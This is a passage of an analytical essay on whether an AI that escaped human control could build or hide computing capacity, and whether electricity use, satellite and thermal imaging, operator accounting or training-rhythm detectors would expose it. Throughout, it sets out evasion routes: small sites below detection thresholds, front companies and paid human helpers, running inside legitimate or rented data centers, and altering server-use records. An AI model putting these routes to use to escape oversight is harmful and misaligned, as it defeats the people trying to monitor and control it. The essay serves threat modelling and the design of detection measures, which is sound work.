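On 8 December, prosecutors announced charges against another defendant in the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that part of the scheme served the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that the defendants allegedly used front companies and deceived US inspectors. No court has ruled on these charges yet.

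Megaspeed had already drawn attention because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to news reports cited by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 would nearly fill the example data center. Finding the gap did not establish where the chips were, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none went to China. In April, Epoch AI also counted Megaspeed and Super Micro as separate cases, so it may have counted some chips twice if the new charges are right.

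Smugglers had to get around a ban, but a front company in the United States or Europe could buy chips for its own use there as long as the seller had no reason to suspect it. An escaped AI's helpers might therefore obtain more chips than the smugglers did. The smuggling cases still show that a well-funded group of people can acquire tens of thousands of chips under false pretenses and may keep them for a year or more before anyone brings charges.

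### Waiting for a grid connection

Chips are useless without power. IEA analysts say that a data center typically takes one to two years to build, and that expanding the electricity network takes much longer. Before connecting a customer as large as the example site, the grid operator has to check that nearby lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, someone has to pay to upgrade them.

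| Place | Situation for new data centers |
|---|---|
| Texas | New connections paused in August 2026 pending an audit |
| Northern Virginia | Waits of up to 10 years |
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin | Average waits of 7 to 10 years, and up to 13 in the most congested areas |
| United Kingdom | Waits of up to 15 years |
| Singapore | Government rations new capacity; a call in 2025 offered 200 MW in total |

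The Virginia figure comes from BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*, a news report on IEA data from 2025. For the five European cities, *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a study by the think tank Interface. The study also found that Dublin had in effect stopped accepting new data centers until 2028, and Frankfurt and the Netherlands until at least 2030. The British figure, from the technology news site DIGIT, is a maximum.

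These waits are long partly because developers request connections for far more projects than they will ever build. In Texas, requests had reached an estimated 474 GW by August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met. The governor ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. The state could refuse to connect projects that do not disclose who owns them and how they are financed (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

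The energy research firm BloombergNEF calculated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Walton reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that the grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December. Texas wanted to screen out speculators, but a front company for an escaped AI would have to answer the same questions. A company with a plausible owner and money in the bank might well pass.

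Adding electricity supply is also slow. *AI Meets the Grid* (2026), by the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, finds that new power plants and batteries near the fastest-growing data center areas in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states have been waiting three to four years to connect to the grid.

### Making power on site

Developers who cannot wait for the grid are turning to on-site generation, mostly with natural gas. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a June 2026 presentation for the IEA, put the US pipeline of such projects at 47 GW. Only about a fifth had started clearing land or building, and the IEA is not convinced that this route is faster than the grid for large sites.

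Long waits for gas turbines are part of the reason. A sales executive said in Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) that Siemens Energy had sold out and was taking orders for 2030 and 2031. An executive at Mitsubishi Power gave a delivery time of five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). The head of Siemens Energy puts the wait at about three years, according to the industry outlet EUCI. His estimate may be shorter because of turbine size, since his company has been adding capacity for medium-sized turbines.

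Smaller machines are easier to get. *The Great Power Up*, a guide for energy investors by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives a typical wait of one to three years for reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines, and two to four years for large turbines. But a site that generates its own power still needs other electrical equipment. Large transformers also take one to three years, and some makers of switchgear, which protects circuits from faults, have sold nearly everything they can make through 2028, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

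An isolated power plant also needs more capacity than the load it serves, because the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second and generators need maintenance. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the demand. A site that draws 140 MW would therefore need 180 to 240 MW of generators. Utility Dive reports that the average turbine price rose in six months from $2,000 per kilowatt to about $3,000. At that price, the generators would add roughly $550 million to $700 million to the cost.

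An escaped AI might manage with less reliable power than a cloud company needs. A cloud company's customers expect nearly constant service, but an AI doing its own research could pause some of its work whenever a generator failed. It would still need a gas pipeline, a supplier and someone to run the plant.

### What permits and neighbors reveal

Anyone building a data center in the United States typically needs building, water and air quality permits, and local governments often publish the documents online. Air quality permits are especially informative because data centers normally keep diesel generators for emergencies. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, and an outsider can often use these to estimate the site's power use. Gas turbines also need an air quality permit. Permit applications may include the site's address, its owner and even blueprints.

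Epoch AI has learned about sites from permits, a tax agreement and a contractor that discussed its part in a Meta project. A site like the example would involve hundreds of people, including electricians, pipefitters, equipment suppliers, bankers and local officials, and most of them would have no reason to keep quiet about it.

The records seldom identify the user. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement between an AI company and its cloud provider for a given data center is often secret, so a front company that declined to name its customer would be following normal industry practice. Epoch AI's list is not meant to be complete and tends to miss sites below 100 MW. Even so, Epoch AI looks for data centers full-time, and by early December 2026 it had still not located about half of the world's AI computing power, nearly all of which belongs to companies that are not trying to hide it.

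Neighbors may investigate more persistently than officials. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many communities worry about electricity prices, water and pollution, and in the second quarter of 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. A covert builder could choose a remote site, but it would be farther from power lines and construction workers, and a very large building would stand out there.

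### Two real sites: Ajman and Memphis

Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, has been building a site in Ajman the same size as the example. It has 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters, about 14 soccer fields. Khazna announced the project in October 2024 and expected the site to be running by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the company's announcements with satellite images. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Khazna's new date for the first phase was December 2026, 26 months after the announcement. That is close to normal, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

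The AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) moved much faster in Memphis, Tennessee, where it put its Colossus 1 data center in a former factory. In July 2024, the city's utility published a site map showing an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW substation. By September, Colossus 1 had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, a little less than the example site would have.

xAI brought in gas turbines rather than wait for the full grid connection. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the company was eligible for permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. By the following spring, aerial photographs showed 35. Residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July 2025 it got approval for 15 permanent ones. The grid connection reached 150 MW by May 2025, ten months after the utility's map, and the utility expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. Connecting to a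 local grid with spare capacity can therefore be much quicker than the long queues elsewhere suggest.

The Memphis site shows that a builder with enough money, an existing building and a willing utility can set up around 100,000 chips in months instead of years. It also shows that this is hard to do unnoticed. The utility published the location of the substations, Elon Musk wrote about the site on social media, and an environmental law group arranged a flight to photograph the turbines. A covert builder would skip the social media posts but could not control the utility or the neighbors. Yet even though Memphis was one of the most closely watched data centers in the world, the 20 extra turbines were already standing when the photographer flew over.

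An escaped AI could speed up the design and the paperwork, and perhaps find a site like the one in Memphis, but it could not make a transformer factory fill its orders faster. If it lacked xAI's advantages, two to three years would be a reasonable guess for the example site, or longer if it had to wait for large turbines or a connection to a crowded grid. If it already had a thousand servers elsewhere, the new site would bring its total to about 8,000. That is three doublings, so d in the earlier formula would be 8 to 12 months. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about as fast, so the AI's share of the total would stay roughly the same.

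### A 1 MW site in an existing building

Most of these obstacles shrink or disappear at a hundredth of the size.

| | 100 MW site | 1 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 57,000 | 570 |
| Cabinets with 72 chips each | 800 | 8 |
| Agents, at 64 per eight-chip server | 450,000 | 4,500 |
| Cost of servers and network | $2.6 billion | $26 million |
| Power for the whole site | up to 140 MW | up to 1.4 MW |
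| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 2 months | 17 years |

Eight cabinets fit in a large room. They need about as much power as a thousand American homes. Many factories and large office buildings already use at least that much, so a tenant might not need a new grid connection. An electrician would have to install heavier wiring and somebody would have to arrange cooling, but nobody would have to clear land, and there would probably be no public hearing. If the equipment were available, the work might take a few months.

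The chips are also easier to get. One seller on the Chinese gray market told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, so two or three such orders would be enough for a 1 MW site. Another seller described a single order for 2,000. The Federation of American Scientists points out that small and medium-sized data centers may occupy existing buildings and lack the features that make large ones recognizable from above.

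Fourteen of these sites would hold the thousand servers that the AI needs to act at scale. Each would need its own landlord and electricity account, and each added site would increase the chance that someone becomes suspicious. A hundred sites would have as many chips as the example data center, but training across them would be less efficient, as in the internet training runs described earlier. Premise 3 is therefore weak for an AI that wants to run a few thousand agents and much stronger for one that wants to train a successor.

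### Human partners, front companies and friendly states

An escaped AI could not carry out either project alone, because someone has to sign the lease, receive the servers and plug them in. The obvious objection to premise 3 is that the AI could get people to do this by paying them, deceiving them or recruiting those who share its aims. It could also work through a company whose employees believed they were building an ordinary cloud business.

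The smuggling cases make this plausible. People with ordinary commercial motives allegedly obtained enough chips for a 100 MW site against the wishes of the US government. It can also be hard to tell who is using chips that a company bought legally. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold their advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. After two or three such steps, the original seller may not know who the user is.

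A large project needs many partners, and any of them might expose it by confessing, making a mistake, quarrelling over money or coming under investigation for something else. This risk is real, but it depends on what the partners know. An electrician who wires a hall for a company with a normal website has nothing to report. The few people who know the truth could reveal everything, but they also have the most to lose. Such secrets can last for a while. The alleged Super Micro scheme began in 2024, the first arrests came in March 2026, and prosecutors charged another defendant nine months later.

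The more an escaped AI spends on new capacity, the more likely it is to be exposed. Someone putting up $3.8 billion will want to know who the customer is and how it will pay. A lender would ask the same, and a tax authority or a grid operator like the one in Texas might too. An AI spending $26 million on a small site would face far fewer questions.

A friendly state could remove many of these obstacles. It could move the project to the front of the grid queue, keep the permits secret and supply chips from its own stock. The main remaining limits would be construction time and, for a country under export controls, the supply of chips. Other governments might still notice the site from space but could not send an inspector. But the AI would depend on officials who know what they are hosting and control its electricity supply. Those officials could withdraw their support or lose power to people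 who oppose the arrangement.

### Scarcity slows everyone

The shortages of memory, turbines and grid capacity affect AI companies, governments and escaped AIs. They limit how fast an escaped AI could grow, but they also slow the companies whose models might be used to find it. They hurt newcomers most, because established companies already have contracts and grid connections.

When chips are hard to buy, owners can charge more to rent out the ones they already have. The shortage also gives an AI or a criminal more reason to steal computing power, because it is worth more. But owners who are short of chips have more reason to notice when some of their chips are doing unfamiliar work.

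These shortages are temporary. Siemens Energy is adding turbine capacity, memory makers are building factories, and the IEA thinks investment in energy equipment and chip manufacturing could let data centers grow faster after 2030. An AI that escaped then might find it easier to buy what it needed, unless governments had decided to check who was buying.

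## What a power draw reveals

A 1 MW site in an existing building can avoid the grid queue and most of the permits, but it still draws power. Premise 4 is that large power draws reveal an escaped AI. Whether a particular draw does so depends on the detection threshold, the smallest load that a method can find reliably without also flagging many unrelated loads.

Anyone who studies electricity data for this purpose has to determine whether there is a large load, whether that load is AI computing, and whether anyone has authorized the computing. Power data is good at showing a large load and can sometimes show that it is AI computing, but it shows almost nothing about authorization.

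Much of the research on finding AI through its electricity use concerns treaties. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement on AI. They proposed energy monitoring as a way to find both secret data centers and forbidden training runs, and classed it as a method a country can use without the other side's consent. They cautioned that rough measurements might catch only large violations. Later work has mostly confirmed that small sites are hard to detect, but has made progress on recognizing training.

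### Finding a large load

A utility knows how much electricity every paying customer uses because it has to bill them. That includes an AI site with a normal account, though the utility has no reason to wonder about it.

A utility can detect stolen electricity, which doesn't appear on anyone's bill, by comparing what it supplies to a neighborhood with what the meters there record. If a transformer delivers 500 kilowatts on average and the meters behind it add up to 420, the missing 80 kilowatts are more than ordinary losses in the wires can explain. This method can detect loads of tens of kilowatts if the area is small enough.

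Another government would not have the electricity bills, so it would have to model the grid from what it knows about power stations, lines and factories, and look for consumption that the model cannot explain. Suppose the model predicts that a region uses 1,000 MW and is typically off by 3 percent, or 30 MW. To keep false alarms rare, the government might react only to gaps of at least three times the typical error, or 90 MW. It would then detect the 140 MW example site but miss a 10 MW site.

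A site with its own power plant might not show up in a grid model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A state could therefore power a large site in secret, but an AI with a front company could hardly do the same.

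Satellite images avoid the need for anyone's records. Epoch AI looks for three things that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then uses the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power. An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' diameter. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

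IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Google's seven cooling towers in Nebraska can remove about 210 MW of heat. Some of that heat comes from lights and power supplies, so cooling capacity lies between the power drawn by the computers (IT power) and the power drawn by the whole facility. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI normally uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At 1.2, the computers in Nebraska could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

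The cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. The actual errors seem to be smaller. Where Epoch AI had other evidence, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

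Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

All of this assumes that the analyst already knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and recommends them mainly for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the threshold lower, at about 10 MW. Their main evidence is an image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and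 3.2 MW. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis.

But there is a good physical reason for a threshold around that level. A 10 MW data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3 percent of small and mid-sized commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100 kW data center fits in a shipping container with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

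A patient search can still find much of the world's AI computing power. In November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 15 percent of it. By 3 December 2026 the list covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. An intelligence agency could presumably find more, but company announcements and news reports helped Epoch AI a lot, and an escaped AI would try to keep its site out of both.

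Thermal cameras can also detect a data center by the heat it gives off. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters. An image from its predecessor shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where one mine uses 700 MW. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu could tell from the image which chillers and transformers were working; an ordinary photograph would not show this.

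It seems plausible that the satellite could find a site drawing only a few megawatts, since even a modest building covers many pixels, but the 700 MW mine doesn't test this. Bakeries, laundries and foundries are warm too, so heat alone wouldn't identify a computing site. A drone flies closer and can pick out one hot shop in a row, but it covers little ground and can be hard to fly legally. GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, a guide for journalists, describes how a reporter who wanted thermal images of one xAI site had to get a drone license, practice for many hours, study the airspace, obtain permits and find a legal place to take off.

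| Method | Smallest site it can plausibly find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own meter | A few kilowatts | The site looks like any other customer |
| Comparing supply with bills | Tens of kilowatts | Finds only stolen electricity |
| Grid model from outside | Around 100 MW | The model's errors hide smaller loads |
| Satellite photographs | About 10 MW | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
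| Thermal satellite images | Perhaps a few megawatts | Many other buildings are warm |
| Thermal drones | Tens of kilowatts | Each flight covers a small area |

The figures for grid models and thermal satellites are rough guesses. All the thresholds also assume that nobody is trying hard to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with active concealment, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

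### Telling AI computing from other loads

Wasil and colleagues suggested estimating how many calculations a data center performs from the energy it receives. At one to two kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, a 10 MW site could power 5,000 to 10,000 of them. If they trained a model for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed, they would do 1 to 2 × 10^25 calculations, or 2 to 4 percent of the calculations used to train Grok 4. This estimate is useful as an upper limit, because a site drawing the same power could be a Bitcoin mine that does no AI training.

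The daily pattern of electricity use can help distinguish a data center, which tends to draw about the same amount around the clock, from most commercial buildings, which use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories also draw steady power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, suggests resolving this ambiguity through inspections, which might mean sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a secret data center. Once inside, they would recognize one immediately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly recommends using satellite and infrared images chiefly in combination with inspections of suspicious sites.

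A faster meter can reveal cycles much shorter than the daily pattern. When many chips train one model together, they all calculate for a fraction of a second, exchange their results, then calculate again. Power drops by about 30 percent during each exchange, so the whole site's power consumption rises and falls regularly, roughly once a second.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a way to find this rhythm with a meter outside the building. The rhythm is hard to find because it drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then finds the strongest continuous path through the pieces, penalizing jumps between frequencies. Researchers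 use the same technique to follow signals in sonar recordings and to search for gravitational waves.

In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute recording. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs when the frequency did not drift, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second; with one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Ordinary smart meters typically record consumption every 15 to 60 minutes, so a utility could not apply this method to the data it already has.

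Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a training run, and most failed. Even against the most effective disguise, the program caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In small experiments, disguises that worked a substantial part of the time increased the computation needed for training by 93 to 267 percent.

These results come from simulated data, since companies do not publish power measurements for whole data centers. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published characteristics of real systems, but they had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against real measurements. They also assigned the main training run 90 percent of the peak power available for AI computing, so the results don't show how well the program would find a small unauthorized run next to a large legitimate one. For this method, an unauthorized run's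 share of the site's power probably matters more than its size in megawatts.

A more serious limitation for premise 4 is that the program distinguishes training from inference, and an escaped AI would mostly be doing inference. A server running 64 agents adds and removes requests all the time, so its power draw has no steady rhythm. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, inference was the innocent activity the program was supposed to ignore. The method could help catch an escaped AI training a successor, but not one running a few thousand copies of itself. It could also raise false alarms, because some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has a rhythm similar to that of training.

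Measurements at the chip can be more specific. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. An investigator can therefore recognize AI inference in a load as small as one 700-watt chip, but only by attaching a probe to it, which requires having already found the site.

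### An AI inside a legitimate data center

Electricity data contains almost no information about whether anyone authorized the computing. It can only contradict a claim that somebody has made, for example that a building is empty or that a company has stopped training.

The main objection to premise 4 is that an AI that takes over chips already in use adds no new load, as in the earlier example of 50 diverted chips, so no method for finding large loads would detect it. The objection is correct for such cases, and it also applies to an AI that rents servers in a busy data center.

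Unexplained chip use can still appear in the operator's own accounts. A data center with 100,000 AI chips has 2.4 million chip-hours to sell or use each day, and its owner has good reason to know how they were used. If a job took chip-hours that nobody ordered or paid for, the total used will not match the total ordered or paid for.

In practice they never match exactly, because jobs crash, engineers run tests, and people label their work carelessly. Suppose the operator can assign 99 percent of its chip-hours to approved jobs. The remaining 24,000 chip-hours a day equal 1,000 chips running around the clock, which could host about 8,000 agents at 64 per eight-chip server. A rogue deployment on one server would use 192 chip-hours a day and increase the unexplained total by less than 1 percent. The accounts therefore have their own detection threshold, which rises with the size of the company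 if the quality of bookkeeping stays the same. Companies can lower it by keeping better records. Reducing the unexplained share to a hundredth of a percent would leave the equivalent of only ten chips unaccounted for.

An AI with administrator access might also alter the records of server use. A power meter that the AI cannot access can help expose this. If the records list a group of servers as idle while the meter shows them drawing full power, either the records or the meter must be wrong. The comparison would not help if the AI ran its agents as part of an approved job, because the records and the meter would then agree. To catch that, somebody would have to notice that the approved job was producing less than it should.

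An escaped AI is even harder to detect on a rented server, because if it orders and pays for its jobs, the cloud provider's accounts contain no unexplained use.

### Illegal cryptocurrency mines in Malaysia

Nobody has yet had to find an escaped AI by its electricity use, but police and utilities have spent years looking for illegal cryptocurrency mines. Miners earn coins by running specialized computers day and night, and in Malaysia many steal the electricity. According to Daily Express' *Illegal crypto mining costs TNB RM4.57b* (2025), the energy ministry reported 13,827 premises that had illegally used electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), lost 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

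The individual sites were small. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, which works out to about 25 per raid. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) gives the same totals in round numbers. A Bitcoin mining machine draws roughly 3 kilowatts, so an average raid shut down about 75 kilowatts.

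A rough estimate from these figures is that the mines lasted about a year on average. The average loss per premises was about 330,000 ringgit. At roughly the normal commercial rate of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for 660,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 75-kilowatt mine for a year. The true average could easily be six months or two years, because a raid may cover several premises and older machines use less power.

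How long a mine operates before it is shut down or moves varies widely. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor raided four rented premises with 71 machines that had been running for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes a mine that moved into a largely empty shopping mall in early 2022. It was gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of it went viral. The report doesn't say whether that mine was stealing power, and mining is legal in Malaysia for people who pay for their electricity and taxes.

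To find illegal crypto miners in Malaysia, police used drones to look for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, and officers on the ground carried sensors that detect irregular power use. Residents phoned in reports of strange noises. TNB used smart meters to find unusual consumption, and The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that it also built a database of suspicious premises. The miners moved often and tried to hide their heat and noise. The ministry did not say how many sites each method had found.

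Large mining companies in the United States buy their electricity openly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW, a thousand times the size of the operation found in a typical Malaysian raid. Large sites are cheaper to run, but miners who have to hide keep theirs small. This gives some support to premise 4, because it suggests that criminals expect a large load to expose them.

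The Malaysian total is much less reassuring. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, 4.57 billion ringgit of stolen electricity is about 9 billion kilowatt-hours over five years and eight months, or a continuous draw of roughly 180 MW. The thousand B300 servers that an AI needs to act at scale would draw 15 to 20 MW. Thieves in one middle-sized country therefore used around ten times that much power on average, spread across thousands of small sites, while the utility was looking for them.

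The authorities eventually found these sites, and the total excludes any they missed. But if a mine lasts a year on average, the authorities shut down only about 8 percent of mines a month, far short of the 50 percent needed to stop an AI that doubles its servers every month. New mines also kept appearing. By early October 2025, the authorities had recorded about 3,000 cases of power theft for mining that year, and Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar* reports the seizure of another 48 machines in November 2026.

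### How AI servers differ from mining machines

The Malaysian hunt began with stolen electricity, which an escaped AI would have little reason to take. The Johor case shows why miners steal it. Over a month, 71 machines would use about 150,000 kilowatt-hours, worth about 77,000 ringgit. According to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026), the suspects reportedly mined coins worth 25,200 to 31,500 Singapore dollars, or about 80,000 to 100,000 ringgit. Paying for the electricity would have taken most of that income, before rent and the technicians' wages.

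At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a server with eight B300 chips costs $36 to $48 a day, while renting the server costs about $1,300. Stealing the electricity would save 3 or 4 percent of the server's rental value and give the utility a reason to investigate. An AI, or the people helping it, could open an account and pay the bill. The utility would then have no missing money to trace, which is how TNB found the miners, and the remaining detection methods would be much weaker on their own.

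AI servers would still give off heat and noise. They have powerful fans, and a room full of them can be as unpleasant for the neighbors as a Bitcoin mine. But an AI needs fewer rooms than a mine does. The 75 kilowatts used by the mining operation in a typical Malaysian raid would run four or five B300 servers, enough for roughly 250 to 300 agents.

In other respects, AI servers are an easier target than mining machines. They cost far more, around $365,000 each by Epoch AI's estimates, so an AI that lost five in a raid would lose about $1.8 million of hardware. Miners can abandon a few dozen old machines and start again elsewhere. AI chips also come from far fewer suppliers, which is one reason to track chips instead of buildings. A mining machine works well enough on a slow internet connection, while an AI that sells its services or coordinates thousands of agents produces much more traffic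 that someone could notice.

### One rogue site among 10,000 loads

A test can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose one of 10,000 similar-sized electrical loads belongs to an escaped AI, and the test gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. It will almost certainly flag the AI's load, but it will also flag about 100 of the others, so any given alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being correct.

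Ten thousand is a realistic number of data centers for investigators to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 100 kilowatts, of which 335 to 1,325 exceeded 10 MW. These counts are probably too low by now, and they include only buildings that people recognize as data centers. If investigators had to consider every business that uses around 100 kilowatts, they would have millions to check.

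| Where investigators look | Number of loads | False alarms if the test errs 1% of the time | If it errs 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 3 to 13 | 0 or 1 |
| Data centers above 100 kilowatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | 100 to 300 | 10 to 30 |
| All businesses using about 100 kilowatts | Millions | Tens of thousands | Thousands |

Police could manage a hundred false alarms. Malaysian police carried out almost 60 mining raids a month, and at that pace they could visit 100 sites in less than two months, but tens of thousands would take them decades. Detection is therefore harder below 10 MW, both because the signal is weaker and because there are many more innocent sites to check.

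Repeating a test produces more false alarms unless investigators combine the results carefully. The training detector of Kimpson and colleagues errs on about 1 percent of five-minute recordings, and a day contains 288 of them. If every positive result raised an alarm, an innocent data center would set off about three false alarms a day, and 10,000 innocent centers would set off nearly 29,000. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence over many recordings and raising an alarm only when the total is strong enough. They designed this rule to keep the chance of ever accusing an innocent site at about one in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. Among 10,000 innocent sites, that would mean about ten false accusations.

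That guarantee holds only if innocent sites behave as the simulation assumes, but real false alarms often have a lasting cause. A data center that processes documents in large batches might set off the detector every week. Investigators can visit such a site once and add it to a list of known false alarms. The owner could change what the machines do after the visit, so investigators would need to recheck the listed sites occasionally.

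A second test can also reduce false alarms, from 100 to one if it errs 1 percent of the time and for unrelated reasons. But a laundry that looks suspicious on a power meter also looks suspicious on a thermal camera, so combining those two methods would remove far fewer false alarms. Errors in records of who bought AI chips, pays the rent or supplies the internet connection are more likely to have unrelated causes. Even a simple list of known data centers and their owners would help. If investigators could vouch for 9,000 of the 10,000 sites, they would have only about ten false alarms left to check.

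## Proposals to track chips and large power users

A list of known data centers and their owners would spare investigators most of those false alarms, but somebody has to compile it and keep it current. Some rules already produce parts of such a list, and researchers and lawmakers have proposed more. Nearly all of these measures target overloaded grids, chip smugglers or rival states. Whether they would also help against an escaped AI depends on how small an operation they cover and who sees the data.

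### Energy rules

A 2026 proposal would use the electricity system as an extra safeguard against dangerous AI. Anyone who wanted a very large grid connection would have to disclose the site's owners, its main customers, and whether it will train or run the most capable models. Outside auditors would check the answers. Developers who complied might move up the queue or get permission to expand later, while those who didn't would wait longer or get less power. After connecting, a site would have to report major changes, such as new chips, new customers or more backup generators. The same duties would apply to on-site generation, so that developers couldn't avoid them by buying gas turbines.

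A separate authority for AI or cybersecurity, not the grid operator, would judge whether a model is safe. The utility would wait for that authority's approval, much as utilities often wait for an electrical inspector before connecting a new building.

Unlike most of the measures in this section, the proposal explicitly covers an AI that has escaped human control. Its main argument is that energy rules and software controls fail for different reasons. An AI that could defeat every monitoring program would still have to deal with meters, fuel deliveries and maintenance staff. It might put off acting until it had solved those problems, which would give people more time to notice it. This seems plausible for an AI that needs a 100 MW site. But by the proposal's own account, energy rules are weakest where dangerous AI is cheap, distributed or hard to tell from ordinary computing, and all three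 could be true of an AI on a few rented servers.

The closest precedent is in Quebec, where the utility Hydro-Québec has a special tariff for cryptocurrency miners with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment. Customers have to declare what their computers will calculate, and can face extra connection costs if the declaration proves wrong within five years. A 50-kilowatt threshold for AI would cover a site with about three B300 servers. The utility would still depend on honest declarations or inspections, since it can't distinguish AI agents from other steady loads using meter readings.

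The European Union has the lowest reporting threshold for data centers in general. Operators must report once a year if a site's computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough to power about 35 B300 servers, which could run more than 2,000 agents. The reports go into an EU-wide database and cover energy, water and waste heat, but not the site's customers or the kind of computing done there.

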